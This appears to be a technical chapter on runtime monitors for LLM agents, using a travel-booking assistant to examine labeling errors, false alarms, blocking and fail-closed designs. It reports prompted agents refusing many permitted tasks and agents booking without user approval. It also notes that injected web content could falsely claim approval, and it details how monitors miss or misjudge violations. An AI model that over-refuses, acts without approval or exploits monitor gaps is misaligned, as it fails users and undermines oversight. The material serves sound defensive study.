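The rules in this system do not express order over time, but a temporal monitor could use the same kind of labeler. A developer of a travel assistant might describe an approval this way: "In reply to the agent's latest offer, the user agreed to book flight f at the stated price." This description specifies the question, the flight and the price, so a capable model should reject "yes, but not that one" and a "yes" about a window seat. It also covers "go ahead" without the developer having to list accepted phrases.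 If there are two early flights, the model can answer Unknown to "fine, the early one then".

Using a model to assign labels is more expensive, because the monitor has to call it for every step, or for every proposition if it asks about each separately. The model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Its errors are harder to predict than those of a word search, because no one can read the rule it applies. An attacker may also be able to influence a model that reads the whole history, since that includes emails and web pages the agent has retrieved, and one of them might contain a false claim that the user has already approved. For a consent label, it is safer to give the model only the agent's latest offer, any earlier list it refers to, and the user's own messages.

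### Labeling each step or judging the whole log

If a language model is already reading the conversation, a developer could skip the monitor and ask the model directly whether the agent broke any rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with their monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance).

They used three simulated environments:

- **IPC-Trucks** comes from a planning competition. A truck with four storage areas has to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules. For example, package 2 must arrive before package 1, and nothing may go into an area that is already full.
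- **TextWorld** is a text game in which the agent cooks a meal. One rule requires it to examine each item on the step after picking it up. Another forbids picking up the knife unless the agent uses it to cut something within the next four steps.
- **ScienceWorld** is a text game about school science. The agent has to measure a substance's temperature, and must do so before putting the substance in a box.

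Several language model agents attempted these tasks. Their prompts included the rules, but they sometimes broke them. Alamdari and colleagues then gave the same logs to four kinds of auditor:

1. A language model that read the log and the rules, and reported the violations.
2. The same, with one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
3. The same as the second, with a list of the propositions that were actually true at each step.
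4. TRAC, with a language model assigning the labels at each step and ordinary code applying the rules. This was the version that restarts a rule after each final verdict.

They scored each method over 40 runs by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TRAC scored highest throughout. When small models only assigned labels for TRAC, they did at least as well as the largest models judging whole logs, and they cost much less to run.

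The third auditor helps explain the difference. Its perfect labels did not reliably improve its score. The judges therefore struggled mainly to work out whether a sequence of known facts broke a rule, and less to recognize the facts.

The comparison favors TRAC in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues defined the correct verdicts as those TRAC gives with perfect labels from the simulator. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labeling errors, while a judge could also lose them by reading a rule differently. Under the knife rule, for example, an auditor must report a violation on the fourth step after the agent picks up the knife, and no earlier.

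They also measured how often each model assigned the right labels.

| Labeler | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues conclude that language models are very good labelers. This conclusion is fair for the two text games, where most labels depend on a single action, such as picking up a knife. In IPC-Trucks, however, all six models scored between 77% and 79% despite large differences in size, which suggests that they lacked information rather than ability. The models were asked whether a given action satisfies a proposition, but whether a storage area is free depends on everything the truck has loaded and unloaded before.

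Consent, like the storage area but unlike the knife, depends on earlier steps. None of the three environments includes a user who approves or refuses anything, so the figures of 98% and 99% do not measure how accurately these models would label approvals.

### Distance, number of rules and number of propositions

Alamdari and colleagues also tested what makes a log hard to judge, using artificial logs in which every step mentions a random animal, shape, color and number. Labeling these steps is trivial, so any mistakes come from reasoning about order. The randomness also prevents a model from guessing the next step, as it could guess that a payment follows an invoice.

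The simple rule in these tests was that event A must occur and event B must occur at some later step:

`eventually (A and next eventually B)`

Here "next" means "at the following step". The complex rule was a tree of such requirements with 16 paths, each a series of events that had to occur in order. A log satisfied the rule if it completed any of these paths. Half the logs satisfied the rule they were tested on, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The models had to answer without tools.

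| What varied | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the relevant events | 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models declined from about 10 steps and fell almost to chance, while the strongest stayed accurate | the strongest models declined too, and smaller ones fell to chance |
| Number of rules to check at once | 1 to 20 | accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | the strongest models declined too |
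| Number of entities described at each step | one to several | smaller models declined, while the strongest stayed accurate | the strongest models declined too |

In the last test, each entity had its own animal, shape, color and number, so more entities meant more propositions. The rule concerned only particular entities, and the others were distractions.

The complex version of the second test is harder to interpret than the others because the distance between events changed along with the number of rules. It was about 23 steps with one rule, 117 with five, 91 with ten and 40 with twenty. The longer distance may therefore explain some of the decline between one rule and five.

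Alamdari and colleagues tried seven kinds of rule in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula added. No version was reliably better than the others across models and rules.

The models in the log audits date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer logs and harder rules. A model that can write and run code could also avoid the problem by writing its own small monitor, which Alamdari and colleagues list as future work. But once the labels are correct, ordinary code already gives the right answer for a rule about order, however far apart the events are, so there is little reason to use a large model for that.

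### The soundness theorem and its premise

The soundness theorem guarantees TRAC's final verdicts only if the labeler L produces no wrong or missing labels. In that case, once TRAC gives a final verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" on any rule in linear temporal logic, no continuation of the run can make that verdict wrong.

The booking rule `(not BookFlight) weak-until UserApproval` forbids booking a flight until the user approves. If the labeler misses an approval, the monitor wrongly flags the next booking, and if it labels an approval the user never gave, the rule allows every later booking in the run.

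Real labelers do not meet this condition. A labeler with 98% accuracy and independent errors would complete a run of 50 labeling decisions without a mistake only 36% of the time. Many errors would be harmless because no rule depends on the mislabeled proposition at that moment. But the theorem guarantees nothing for a run with even one error, and it gives no way to tell which errors are harmless.

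A perfect labeler also requires every proposition to have a correct value. BookFlight has one because the agent either called the tool or did not. A customer's "go ahead" is arguably not a confirmation under the airline's policy, although most people would take it as one. The developer has to define what counts as consent in the proposition's description before such replies have a correct label and anyone can measure the labeler's accuracy. For real deployments, Sikaroudi advises using a structured confirmation, such as a button, so that the monitor does not have to interpret the customer's words.

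## When an output fits no label or several

In the llmcontract documentation on PyPI, a single line of code labels each of the model's responses as either ToolCall or FinalAnswer. It cannot mark a response as uncertain, so even an empty response is labeled FinalAnswer.

### What the one-line labeler gets wrong

In the documented protocol for the agent loop, a tool result follows ToolCall, while FinalAnswer moves the monitor to its last state, where it accepts no further events. If a response labeled FinalAnswer wasn't final and the conversation continues, the monitor is out of sync and rejects the next legitimate request, which is a false violation. The opposite error is a missed violation, in which the monitor accepts a run that breaks the protocol.

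| The model's response | Label | What usually happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | FinalAnswer | the host program asks the model to continue | desynchronization, then a false violation |
| text cut off at the length limit | FinalAnswer | the host program requests the rest | desynchronization, then a false violation |
| tool call cut off at the length limit | ToolCall | the host program repeats the request with a higher limit | false violation, because the monitor expects a tool result |
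| refusal | FinalAnswer | the host program tries another model | desynchronization, then a false violation |
| clarifying question | FinalAnswer | the user answers and the host program sends a new request | desynchronization, then a false violation |
| tool call written as plain text | FinalAnswer | no tool runs and the loop stops | missed violation, because the session counts as complete |
| text together with a tool call | ToolCall | the host program runs the tool | correct here, but the text produces no event |
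| two tool calls | ToolCall | the host program runs both and reports two results | false violation at the second result |

According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns an empty response after receiving tool results. Repeating the request unchanged doesn't help, so Anthropic recommends adding a new user message such as "Please continue" as a last resort. But llmcontract's client wrapper checks each request before it calls the model, so the false violation would keep the new message from reaching the model.

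A refusal from Claude also arrives as a normal response, not as an error. Anthropic suggests retrying the refused request on another Claude model. If the client sends the retry as a new monitored request, the monitor reports a violation. This doesn't happen when Anthropic's servers switch models themselves, because the monitor then receives only one request.

Whether a clarifying question can be labelled FinalAnswer depends on how long each monitor lasts. A developer who creates a new monitor for every user message can reasonably give "Morning or evening?" that label, since the loop ends there. But a monitor for the booking protocol has to last the whole conversation, because the search and the approval happen in different turns.

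When a tool call appears as plain text, the fault can lie in the model or in the software that runs it. Many open models write a tool call as specially marked text, which a parser converts into a structured call. If the parser fails, the text stays in the response as if it were an answer. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting Tool Calls* warns that model and parser faults look the same in the response, and tells developers to request the model's raw output to find the cause. A user in the forum thread *Gemini responds with structured / JSON-like output only when Function Calling is enabled* posted a similar text response containing a tool's name and arguments.

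These failures can be very common when the software is badly configured. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2, an older open model, on the vLLM serving software. The developer's own service produced about 1,300 valid tool calls on the benchmark, but the first vLLM run produced only 218. Most of the loss came from a badly formatted prompt, which led the model to write ordinary text instead of calling a tool. The parser also discarded some usable calls because their identifiers had the form `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`. In both cases, the one-line labeler would have reported a final answer.

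After the fixes, the model attempted 1,325 calls, and 318 still failed validation. Some were calls to tools the request had not offered. The labeler would label all of these ToolCall, because it checks only whether a call is present.

Text that accompanies a tool call causes no problems in the loop protocol, but it can in the booking protocol. Suppose one response presents three flights and also calls a currency converter. A labeler that returns one label per response omits the PresentOptions label, and the monitor then rejects the user's approval. The labeler that Alamdari and colleagues define can return both labels, but as an unordered set, so the developer has to decide which event the session automaton receives first.

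The false violation for two tool calls is easy to overlook because the documented loop ignores the value that the monitor returns for each tool result. The program therefore continues until the next request, when the halted monitor returns Blocked. In an announcement on OpenAI's forum, Brian describes a setting that limits each response to one tool call. This would avoid the violation, but each independent search would then need its own response.

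### Using the reason the model stopped

A better labeler would first check why the model stopped. Each Claude response includes this information, with separate values for a tool call, a length limit, a refusal and a natural end. OpenAI's API has a similar field. The labeler could then reserve FinalAnswer for a natural end with some text in the response, and use a new label, Incomplete, for empty, cut-off and refused responses. The protocol needs a matching branch:

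`rec Loop.!Request.?{ToolCall.!ToolResult.Loop, Incomplete.Loop, FinalAnswer.end}`

This also covers paused responses. When Claude uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, the response can pause after ten rounds by default, and the host program has to send it back to continue. A paused response may contain no call for the host program to run, so the one-line labeler could wrongly label it as an answer.

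The reason for stopping doesn't distinguish clarifying questions or tool calls written as text from answers, because the model ends all three naturally. A labeler has to read the text to tell them apart.

### How one wrong label spreads

User messages can be just as hard to classify. Suppose the agent offers to book a 7:15 flight to Rome and the user replies, "sounds good, is breakfast included?" The user may want the agent to book now, or may be waiting to hear about breakfast. The earlier booking protocol with choices has labels for an approval, a new search and a refusal, but none for a question. A developer could add one:

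`rec S.!SearchFlights.?FlightResults.rec P.!PresentOptions.?{UserApproval.!BookFlight.?BookingConfirmation.end, Question.P, NewSearch.S, Decline.end}`

The states are numbered as before. After an offer, the monitor is in state 3. A question returns it to state 2, where the agent has to answer and make its offer again. Suppose the user was waiting to hear about breakfast, but the labeler returns UserApproval.

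| Event | Correct label | Label given | Correct state | Monitor's state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent offers the flight | PresentOptions | PresentOptions | 3 | 3 | Ok |
| "sounds good, is breakfast included?" | Question | UserApproval | 2 | 4 | Ok |
| the agent answers and offers the flight again | PresentOptions | PresentOptions | 3 | halted | Violation: expected `!BookFlight` |
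| "yes, book it" | UserApproval | UserApproval | 4 | halted | Blocked |
| the agent books the flight | BookFlight | BookFlight | 5 | halted | Blocked |
| the airline confirms | BookingConfirmation | BookingConfirmation | 6 | halted | Blocked |

The labeler makes one mistake and then labels four events correctly, but the monitor accepts none of the four. The monitor also reports the violation at the wrong place, since the agent behaved properly throughout. If the agent had instead booked the flight without answering, the same wrong label would have hidden a real violation.

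Some wrong labels do less damage. The temporal rule `(not BookFlight) weak-until UserApproval` depends on only two labels, so mistaking a question for a refusal doesn't affect it. A session type is more sensitive to labeling errors because it uses every label to determine the next state.

Errors also accumulate over a run. At 98% accuracy per event, with independent errors, only about 67% of 20-event traces are labeled entirely correctly (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Raising this to 95% would require about 99.7% accuracy per event. Real errors are probably not independent, because a labeler that mislabels a phrase once is likely to mislabel it again. At 98% accuracy, more than 67% of traces would then be free of errors, but the others would contain several.

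### Why most alarms can be false

When real violations are rare, even a low rate of labeling errors can produce most of the alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs of 20 events each, and detects 90 of the 100 runs that violate the protocol. If the labels are 98% accurate, about 3,290 of the other 9,900 runs contain a wrong label. If only one in ten of those runs raises an alarm, the monitor produces about 329 false alarms and 90 correct ones.

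| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that violate the protocol | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Runs that follow it | 329 | 9,571 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 419 | 9,581 | 10,000 |

Nearly four in five alarms are false, although the monitor detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 3% of correct runs. If every run with a wrong label caused an alarm, as could nearly happen with a strict session type, 97% of alarms would be false. The share of false alarms falls when agents misbehave more often. If 2,000 of the 10,000 runs were violations, with the same detection rate and one in ten labeling errors causing an alarm, only about 13% of alarms would be false.

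These numbers are invented, but they show why a labeler's accuracy is a poor guide to an alarm's reliability. A developer also needs to know how common violations are and which labeling errors change a verdict.

### When no monitor can be exact

A better labeler can't always remove the doubt. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a monitor receives enough information. Let H be the set of histories that can occur in a deployment. For a history τ, let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives and b(τ) the correct answer to the question it has to decide. An exact monitor exists if and only if:

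for all τ and τ′ in H, obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

If two histories look the same to the monitor but need different answers, the monitor gets one wrong because it gives both the same answer. If histories that look the same always need the same answer, a table that maps each view to its answer is an exact monitor, though the proof does not show how to build a practical one.

The incident agent's events no longer met this condition after Ferrando removed the incidents' identifiers, because the monitor could not determine whether an approval and a report concerned the same incident.

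The breakfast reply can fail the condition in two ways. First, the labeler may give both it and "yes, book it" the label UserApproval. The monitor then can't tell the two replies apart, though passing the monitor more of the text would help. Second, the wording may be ambiguous. One user could type the breakfast reply to request an immediate booking and another could type it while still deciding, and no labeler can tell which is meant from the text alone.

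A developer can sometimes solve this by defining the label so that the text alone determines it. If the application's policy is that a reply containing an unanswered question never counts as approval, this reply is not an approval. This adds a message for users who did want to book. Rejecting every ambiguous booking would have a similar effect, but as Ferrando notes, it rejects some safe requests and doesn't recover the missing information.

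Later events can also reveal what an earlier one meant. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives examples of systems with an error the monitor can't observe. If a visible signal always follows the error and never appears otherwise, the monitor can eventually infer that the error occurred. In one example the signal comes within two steps, and in another it can take arbitrarily long. If runs with and without the error look identical forever, the monitor can never infer it. For the travel assistant, a later message asking "why haven't you booked it yet?" would show that the earlier reply was an approval, but a monitor that has to decide whether to allow a booking can't wait for it.

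Some rules are also less sensitive than others to faults in the trace. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) develops a logic for asking which properties are immune to a given kind of corruption, such as lost or reordered messages. For example, losing a search event or reporting an approval twice does not change the verdict on the rule "no booking before approval", but swapping the approval and the booking does.

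### Reporting an unrecognized event

When the labeler can't choose a label with enough confidence, it can report this to the monitor. llmcontract provides the value UNRECOGNIZED for this. The monitor then returns Unrecognized, which is neither Ok nor Violation. The monitor stays in its current state, records the event in its trace and continues to accept events.

After the breakfast reply, the monitor would remain in state 3, with the user's decision still pending. The agent could answer that breakfast is included and ask whether to book, and a clear "yes" would then move the monitor to state 4. If the agent booked immediately after the ambiguous reply, the monitor would report a violation.

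State 3 accepts only messages from the user, so the monitor returns a violation if the host program reports the agent's follow-up question as `!PresentOptions`. In the documentation's example, the program does not report the question, which avoids the violation but leaves a gap in the monitor's record of what the user agreed to.

Staying in the same state is also wrong if the unrecognized message changed the state of the conversation. Suppose the labeler can't classify "hmm, what about Milan instead?" and the agent correctly begins a new search. The monitor is still in state 3 and reports the search as a violation.

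The developer also has to set a confidence threshold for accepting a label. If it is too low, wrong labels get through, and if it is too high, the agent keeps asking users questions they have already answered. No threshold helps when the labeler assigns a wrong label with high confidence. Developers who use llmcontract's LangChain module have a further problem, because Unrecognized is available only with the library's text notation.

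### A branch that asks again

A protocol can instead include the unrecognized reply as one of its branches. The documentation on PyPI gives this example:

`rec Loop.!Ask.?{Yes.end, No.end, Unrecognized.Loop}`

In the booking protocol, an `Unrecognized.P` branch beside `Question.P` would return the monitor to state 2. The agent would have to present the flight again before the user could approve it, and the monitor would record this second offer as a normal event. The breakfast reply would have the same result whether it was labeled `Question` or `Unrecognized`, so the labeler only has to determine whether a message is a clear approval, refusal or request for a new search.

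The agent may get stuck asking for clarification. If the labeler fails on 10% of clear approvals and its errors are independent, one approving user in ten gets an extra question and one in a hundred gets two. But a user who always approves with a phrase the labeler doesn't recognize may never complete the booking. The monitor won't report this, since the protocol allows the question to be repeated any number of times.

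A developer can limit the loop by writing out the attempts:

`!Ask.?{Yes.end, No.end, Unrecognized.!Ask.?{Yes.end, No.end, Unrecognized.!ShowButtons.?{Yes.end, No.end}}}`

After two unclear replies, the agent shows buttons, so the labeler has nothing to interpret. Each extra attempt makes the protocol longer, but for a purchase, asking the user is probably still the best remedy because only the user has the missing information.

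### Tracking every possible state

A monitor can also continue without choosing a label. The labeler returns every label that might be correct, and the monitor keeps a set of possible states instead of one. If S is the current set, C the set of candidate labels and δ the transition function, the new set is:

S′ = { δ(s, c) : s is in S and c is in C }

The set has to include a permanent violation state, V, for label sequences that break the protocol. Dropping those sequences would amount to assuming that the agent had behaved correctly.

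| Event | Candidate labels | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the agent offers the flight | PresentOptions | 3 |
| "sounds good, is breakfast included?" | UserApproval, Question | 4 or 2 |
| *if the agent then books the flight* | BookFlight | 5 or V |
| *if the agent instead answers and offers the flight again* | PresentOptions | V or 3 |

Bollig gives a suitable rule for verdicts. The monitor reports that a property holds only if it holds in every execution consistent with the observations, and that it fails only if it fails in all of them. Otherwise it reports "?". After the immediate booking, one possible state is normal and the other is a violation, so the monitor has to return "not decidable yet".

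The monitor returns the same verdict if the agent answers and repeats the offer, and it will never reach a firm verdict of "allowed" because V is permanent. But the only possible fault is that the agent asked again after receiving an approval, which harms nobody. If the protocol allows the agent to repeat its offer after an approval, both possible states lead back to state 3, and the monitor is again certain of its state. Permitting harmless extra questions therefore also lets the monitor recover from ambiguous replies.

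Tracking the set of possible states takes little time or memory when the automaton is small. Ten ambiguous replies, each with two possible labels, produce 1,024 label sequences, but the booking monitor never needs to store more than its seven normal states and V. Tracking the set also avoids backtracking, in which a monitor follows one possible path and tries another if that one fails. Ancona and colleagues describe backtracking as extremely inefficient.

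The main drawback of allowing several labels is that the monitor may not reach a verdict. A labeler that returns many candidates is more likely to include the correct one, but it also leaves the monitor with more possible states. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) reduces this problem by letting developers state assumptions about the run. Its monitor represents missing or imprecise values as unknowns in a formula, and the assumptions exclude some of the possible values. For example, a developer could assume that users never approve and ask a question in the same message. The monitor would then reach a verdict on the breakfast reply, but the verdict would be wrong whenever a user did both.

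*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) also studies events that a monitor can't tell apart. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) develops a three-valued logic for messages that arrive late or not at all. Its prototype processed hundreds of events per second. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) reports several thousand per second for rules without data values, and warns that handling delays together with an expressive language is computationally demanding. One conversation with a travel assistant produces far fewer events per second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

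### Probabilities over states

A set of states doesn't show which state is most likely. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on this problem with reward machines, automata that track an agent's progress through a task and determine its reward. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) replaces the single current state with a belief, which is a probability for each state. *RM-VLM* (2026) applies the idea to labels from a vision-language model and warns that following a single state when labels are unreliable can make an agent perform much worse.

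To update the belief, the monitor needs to know how often the labeler makes each kind of error and which labels are likely in each state. In outline, the update is:

p′(u′) ∝ Σ p(u) × P(L | u) × P(L̃ | L)

Here L̃ is the label the labeler returned, and L is a possible true label. The sum covers every pair of a state u and a true label L that leads to the new state u′. The sign ∝ means that the monitor then scales the results to add up to 1.

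Suppose the monitor is certain that it is in state 3, where half of all replies are approvals and half are questions. The labeler returns UserApproval for 95% of approvals and, wrongly, for 10% of questions. If it labels the breakfast reply UserApproval, the probability of a real approval is:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

An average error rate can be misleading for an unusual message. If the labeler wrongly returns UserApproval for 60% of questions that begin with "sounds good", and the other figures stay the same, the probability falls to 0.61. The developer would need enough hand-labeled conversations to measure how the error rate varies by type of message.

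The host program also has to turn a belief into a decision. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the reward over possible transitions, weighted by their probabilities, which works well for training. But the host program must either make a booking or not. The developer might require a probability of at least 99% before the agent books, and have it ask again otherwise.

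The monitor must not treat the agent's own actions as evidence of approval. Suppose the agent tries to book after 95% of real approvals and after 5% of questions. If the monitor updated on the attempted booking, the probability of approval would rise from 0.90 to above 0.99 and meet the threshold, even though the user had provided no new evidence. The monitor would be relying on the good behavior it is supposed to check.

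Probabilities can also help with missing events. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) considers programs that sometimes switch monitoring off to save computing power. The trace then has gaps, so the monitor can only estimate the probability that the run satisfied a rule. Ancona and colleagues describe related work that fills such gaps with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a system whose states are not directly visible. An agent's developer would need many recorded runs to build such a model, and might have to rebuild it whenever the language model changed.

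### Resetting the monitor

Since llmcontract's monitor halts at the first violation, a developer might restart it. In the example with the wrong label, the violation occurs when the agent answers the question about breakfast and offers the flight again. Restarting returns the monitor to state 0, where a search should come next. The user's next message, "yes, book it", then causes a second false violation.

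A reset also deletes history that later decisions need. Ferrando warns that it can delete an approval or the withdrawal of one. If it deletes an approval, the monitor rejects a legitimate booking. Deleting a withdrawal is more dangerous when the host program restores approvals from its own records, because the monitor may then accept a booking the user has cancelled.

Ferrando recommends checking only whether the current request is acceptable, given everything that has happened. This check can reject a booking, keep the history and accept a later booking after the user approves. A separate monitor can keep a permanent record of the violation. In Ferrando's tests, AgenticRV blocked a report containing a secret and later allowed a public one, without resetting the history of approvals. The check prevents one rejection from blocking everything afterwards, but it doesn't correct a wrong label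 in the history.

llmcontract's saved traces offer a way to do that. A host program could replace the wrong `?UserApproval` with `?Question` and replay the corrected trace. The new monitor would be in the right state, with the rest of its history intact. Someone, or another program, first has to discover which label was wrong, which requires the original messages. The correction also can't undo a booking that the agent has already made.

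### Rewriting the protocol for events the monitor may miss

If a developer knows in advance that the monitor will miss certain events, they can adjust the protocol instead. Ancona and colleagues give each type of event a likelihood L that the monitor observes it when it happens. The developer also chooses a threshold, Th. A program then rewrites the protocol by three rules:

- If L is greater than Th, the event stays in the protocol.
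- If L is greater than 0 but no greater than Th, the event becomes optional.
- If L is 0, the program removes the event.

If the protocol required an event that the monitor can't observe, the monitor would wait for a message that never reaches it and report a false violation. Making every imperfectly observed event optional would make the protocol large, so events that the monitor observes more reliably than the threshold stay mandatory. Ancona and colleagues tested this on an auction protocol in which the monitor observed half of the purchases. All purchases became optional at a threshold of 0.7 and stayed mandatory at 0.4.

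They recommend keeping the full protocol and deriving the reduced version from it, since different monitors may observe different events and the events a monitor observes can change. A travel assistant might need one reduced version for its website, where users click a button, and another for text messages.

For approvals, however, the method removes the protection the developer wanted. Suppose the labeler recognizes 80% of typed approvals and the threshold is 0.9. UserApproval becomes optional, so the monitor accepts a booking with or without an approval. After the breakfast reply, the agent could book immediately without a violation. With a threshold of 0.7, approval would stay mandatory, but the monitor would wrongly reject the booking after one in five real approvals.

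The method also assumes that events may go missing but that the labeler never invents them, so it doesn't help when a question is labeled as an approval. It suits routine events better. If the airline's search results sometimes fail to reach the monitor, making FlightResults optional avoids false violations and still prevents the agent from booking without approval.

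## From verdict to action

The host program can respond to a violation in several ways. From weakest to strongest, the main ones are:

| Response | When it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| log the violation | during the run or afterwards | a record of events |
| return an error to the model | before the model's next response | a way to add messages to the conversation |
| block the call | after the model requests it, before the tool runs | an observation point that can hold the call |
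| pause for a person | before the tool runs, or before the model's next turn | a saved run and someone to answer |
| offer only the tools that are legal now | before the model responds | control over the tool list in each request |
| constrain generation | while the model writes the call | access to the model's token probabilities |

A program can combine several responses to a violation. According to *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, llmcontract's LangChain module runs a function of the developer's choice after a violation. That function can log the violation, stop the run with an exception, or return an error message to the model. An error message doesn't prevent the violation by itself. If the tool has already run, the model receives the message after the customer has paid. If the program returns the message instead of running the tool, it also blocks the call.

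### Attempts and effects

Ferrando distinguishes an attempt from its effect. When a program blocks an unapproved booking, the agent has attempted the booking but no ticket is issued. The attempt belongs in the audit record, but not in the list of actions the agent has completed.

Suppose a monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved booking". One blocked request breaks this rule permanently, since nothing later can undo the request. If the host program blocks every call while the monitor is in violation, it also rejects valid bookings:

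| Event | Monitor of all attempts | Check of the current request |
|---|---|---|
| the agent requests a booking without approval | violation, blocked | blocked |
| the user approves the flight | still in violation | approval recorded |
| the agent requests the booking again | still in violation, blocked | allowed |

The monitor in the middle column correctly reports the earlier fault, but its verdict is not evidence that the second booking is unsafe. Its behaviour suits a task that the developer wants to abandon after one fault. Other tasks need the check in the last column, which Ferrando prefers to resetting the monitor. ContrAgent gets the same result by dropping rejected calls from its trace.

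Sometimes the program cannot determine whether an action took effect, for example when the connection drops after it sends a booking. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a monitor whose policies are programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The monitor records a reservation before each tool runs and adds the outcome afterwards: success, failure or unknown. A single-use operation becomes unavailable as soon as its reservation exists. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays and the program does not retry automatically, so the customer cannot end up with two tickets. However, a booking that did fail has to wait until someone finds out what happened.

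### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that blocking prevents unsafe effects under four conditions. Let L be the set of acceptable sequences of completed effects. L contains the empty sequence, and if it contains a sequence, it also contains every prefix of that sequence. Let u be the effects completed so far and x the effect the agent now requests. The gate, the check that decides whether to release x, has to determine whether ux is in L. The conditions are:

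1. Every effect passes through a point where the program can hold it.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks the real u.
3. The program must wait for the gate, and the gate rejects every x for which ux is not in L.
4. After a rejection or a failure, the program does hold the effect back.

The proof is by induction on the completed effects. At the start u is empty, so it is in L. Suppose u is in L and the agent requests x. If the program blocks x, u stays the same. If it releases x, conditions 3 and 4 guarantee that ux is in L. The completed sequence is therefore in L after every request.

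Meeting the conditions is much harder than proving the induction. An agent that can buy a ticket through an unmonitored web browser violates the first condition. Two simultaneous bookings that each fit the customer's budget but together exceed it can violate the second. A labeler that mistakes a question for an approval violates the third, and a program that lets calls through when its monitor crashes violates the fourth. The proof also doesn't cover replacing a call with a safer one, because the replacement is a new effect that needs its own check.

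Sankar and colleagues strengthen the third condition. They prove in Lean that the code deciding each call gives the answer that the policy's temporal logic requires, for every possible history. They do not prove that the policy matches the company's written rules or that the facts supplied to it are true. In tests with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, LeanGuard reduced the number of forbidden calls that changed data from at least 33 to zero.

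### When no usable verdict arrives

A monitor can crash, run out of time or lack the information to decide. When that happens, a program that fails open lets the call go ahead, and one that fails closed blocks it. AgenticRV lets the developer choose, although it can fail closed only where it can hold the operation. For a travel assistant, it seems reasonable to fail open on flight searches and closed on purchases.

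Missing data can make a program fail open by accident. Suppose a rule forbids cancelling a non-refundable ticket, and the ticket's record has no fare type. A careless program evaluates "non-refundable" as false and allows the cancellation. LeanGuard treats an evaluation error as different from false, and its decision rule is:

allow = (some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition holds) and (no evaluation error)

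A permit marks an action as belonging to an authorized class, so an action that no permit covers is also blocked.

Failing closed can block legitimate work. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, it stopped 72 because of faults in its own adapter. The disruption was much greater on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where Sankar and colleagues gave the agents no permission to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, ordinary success stayed at about 75%.

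### Blocking with an explanation

Each ContrAgent contract specifies what happens when the agent breaks it. The default is to block the call, but a contract can instead redirect it to a safe action or escalate it to a person. The model receives a message with the contract's identifier, a short reason and, where possible, the next step. For example, the message after a premature refund call might include an instruction to call `check_policy` first.

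Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no procedures and no monitor | 91% | 32% | none |
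| procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The agent behind the 32% figure had never received the procedures, so the figure does not measure disobedience. The prompted agent is a more informative comparison. The prompt made it refuse many tasks that the procedures allow, and this got worse as the procedures grew. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% in every group, and its safety rate was at least 92%.

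With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety dropped to 45% while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. But ContrAgent's success fell to 68%. A monitor can enforce rules that a model fails to retain, but it can't give the model the ability to complete the task.

SOPBench suits this method well because its procedures are explicit graphs of constraints that convert directly into contracts. A policy written in ordinary prose would be harder to convert.

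### Pausing for a person

llmcontract can pause a run for approval before the model's next turn. The developer marks a transition such as UserApproval as an interrupt, and when the monitor reaches the state before it, LangGraph stops the run until someone responds. LangChain's own approval component instead pauses after the model has responded, when there is a specific tool call to review.

The reviewer in the forum thread considered the earlier pause stricter because the model can't compose a booking until the user has answered. But the earlier pause doesn't stop calls from the turn that led to it, because they have already run. The user also approves the session's next step rather than a particular call, so the model could still write a call for the wrong flight afterwards. A later pause can show the user the exact flight and price in the call.

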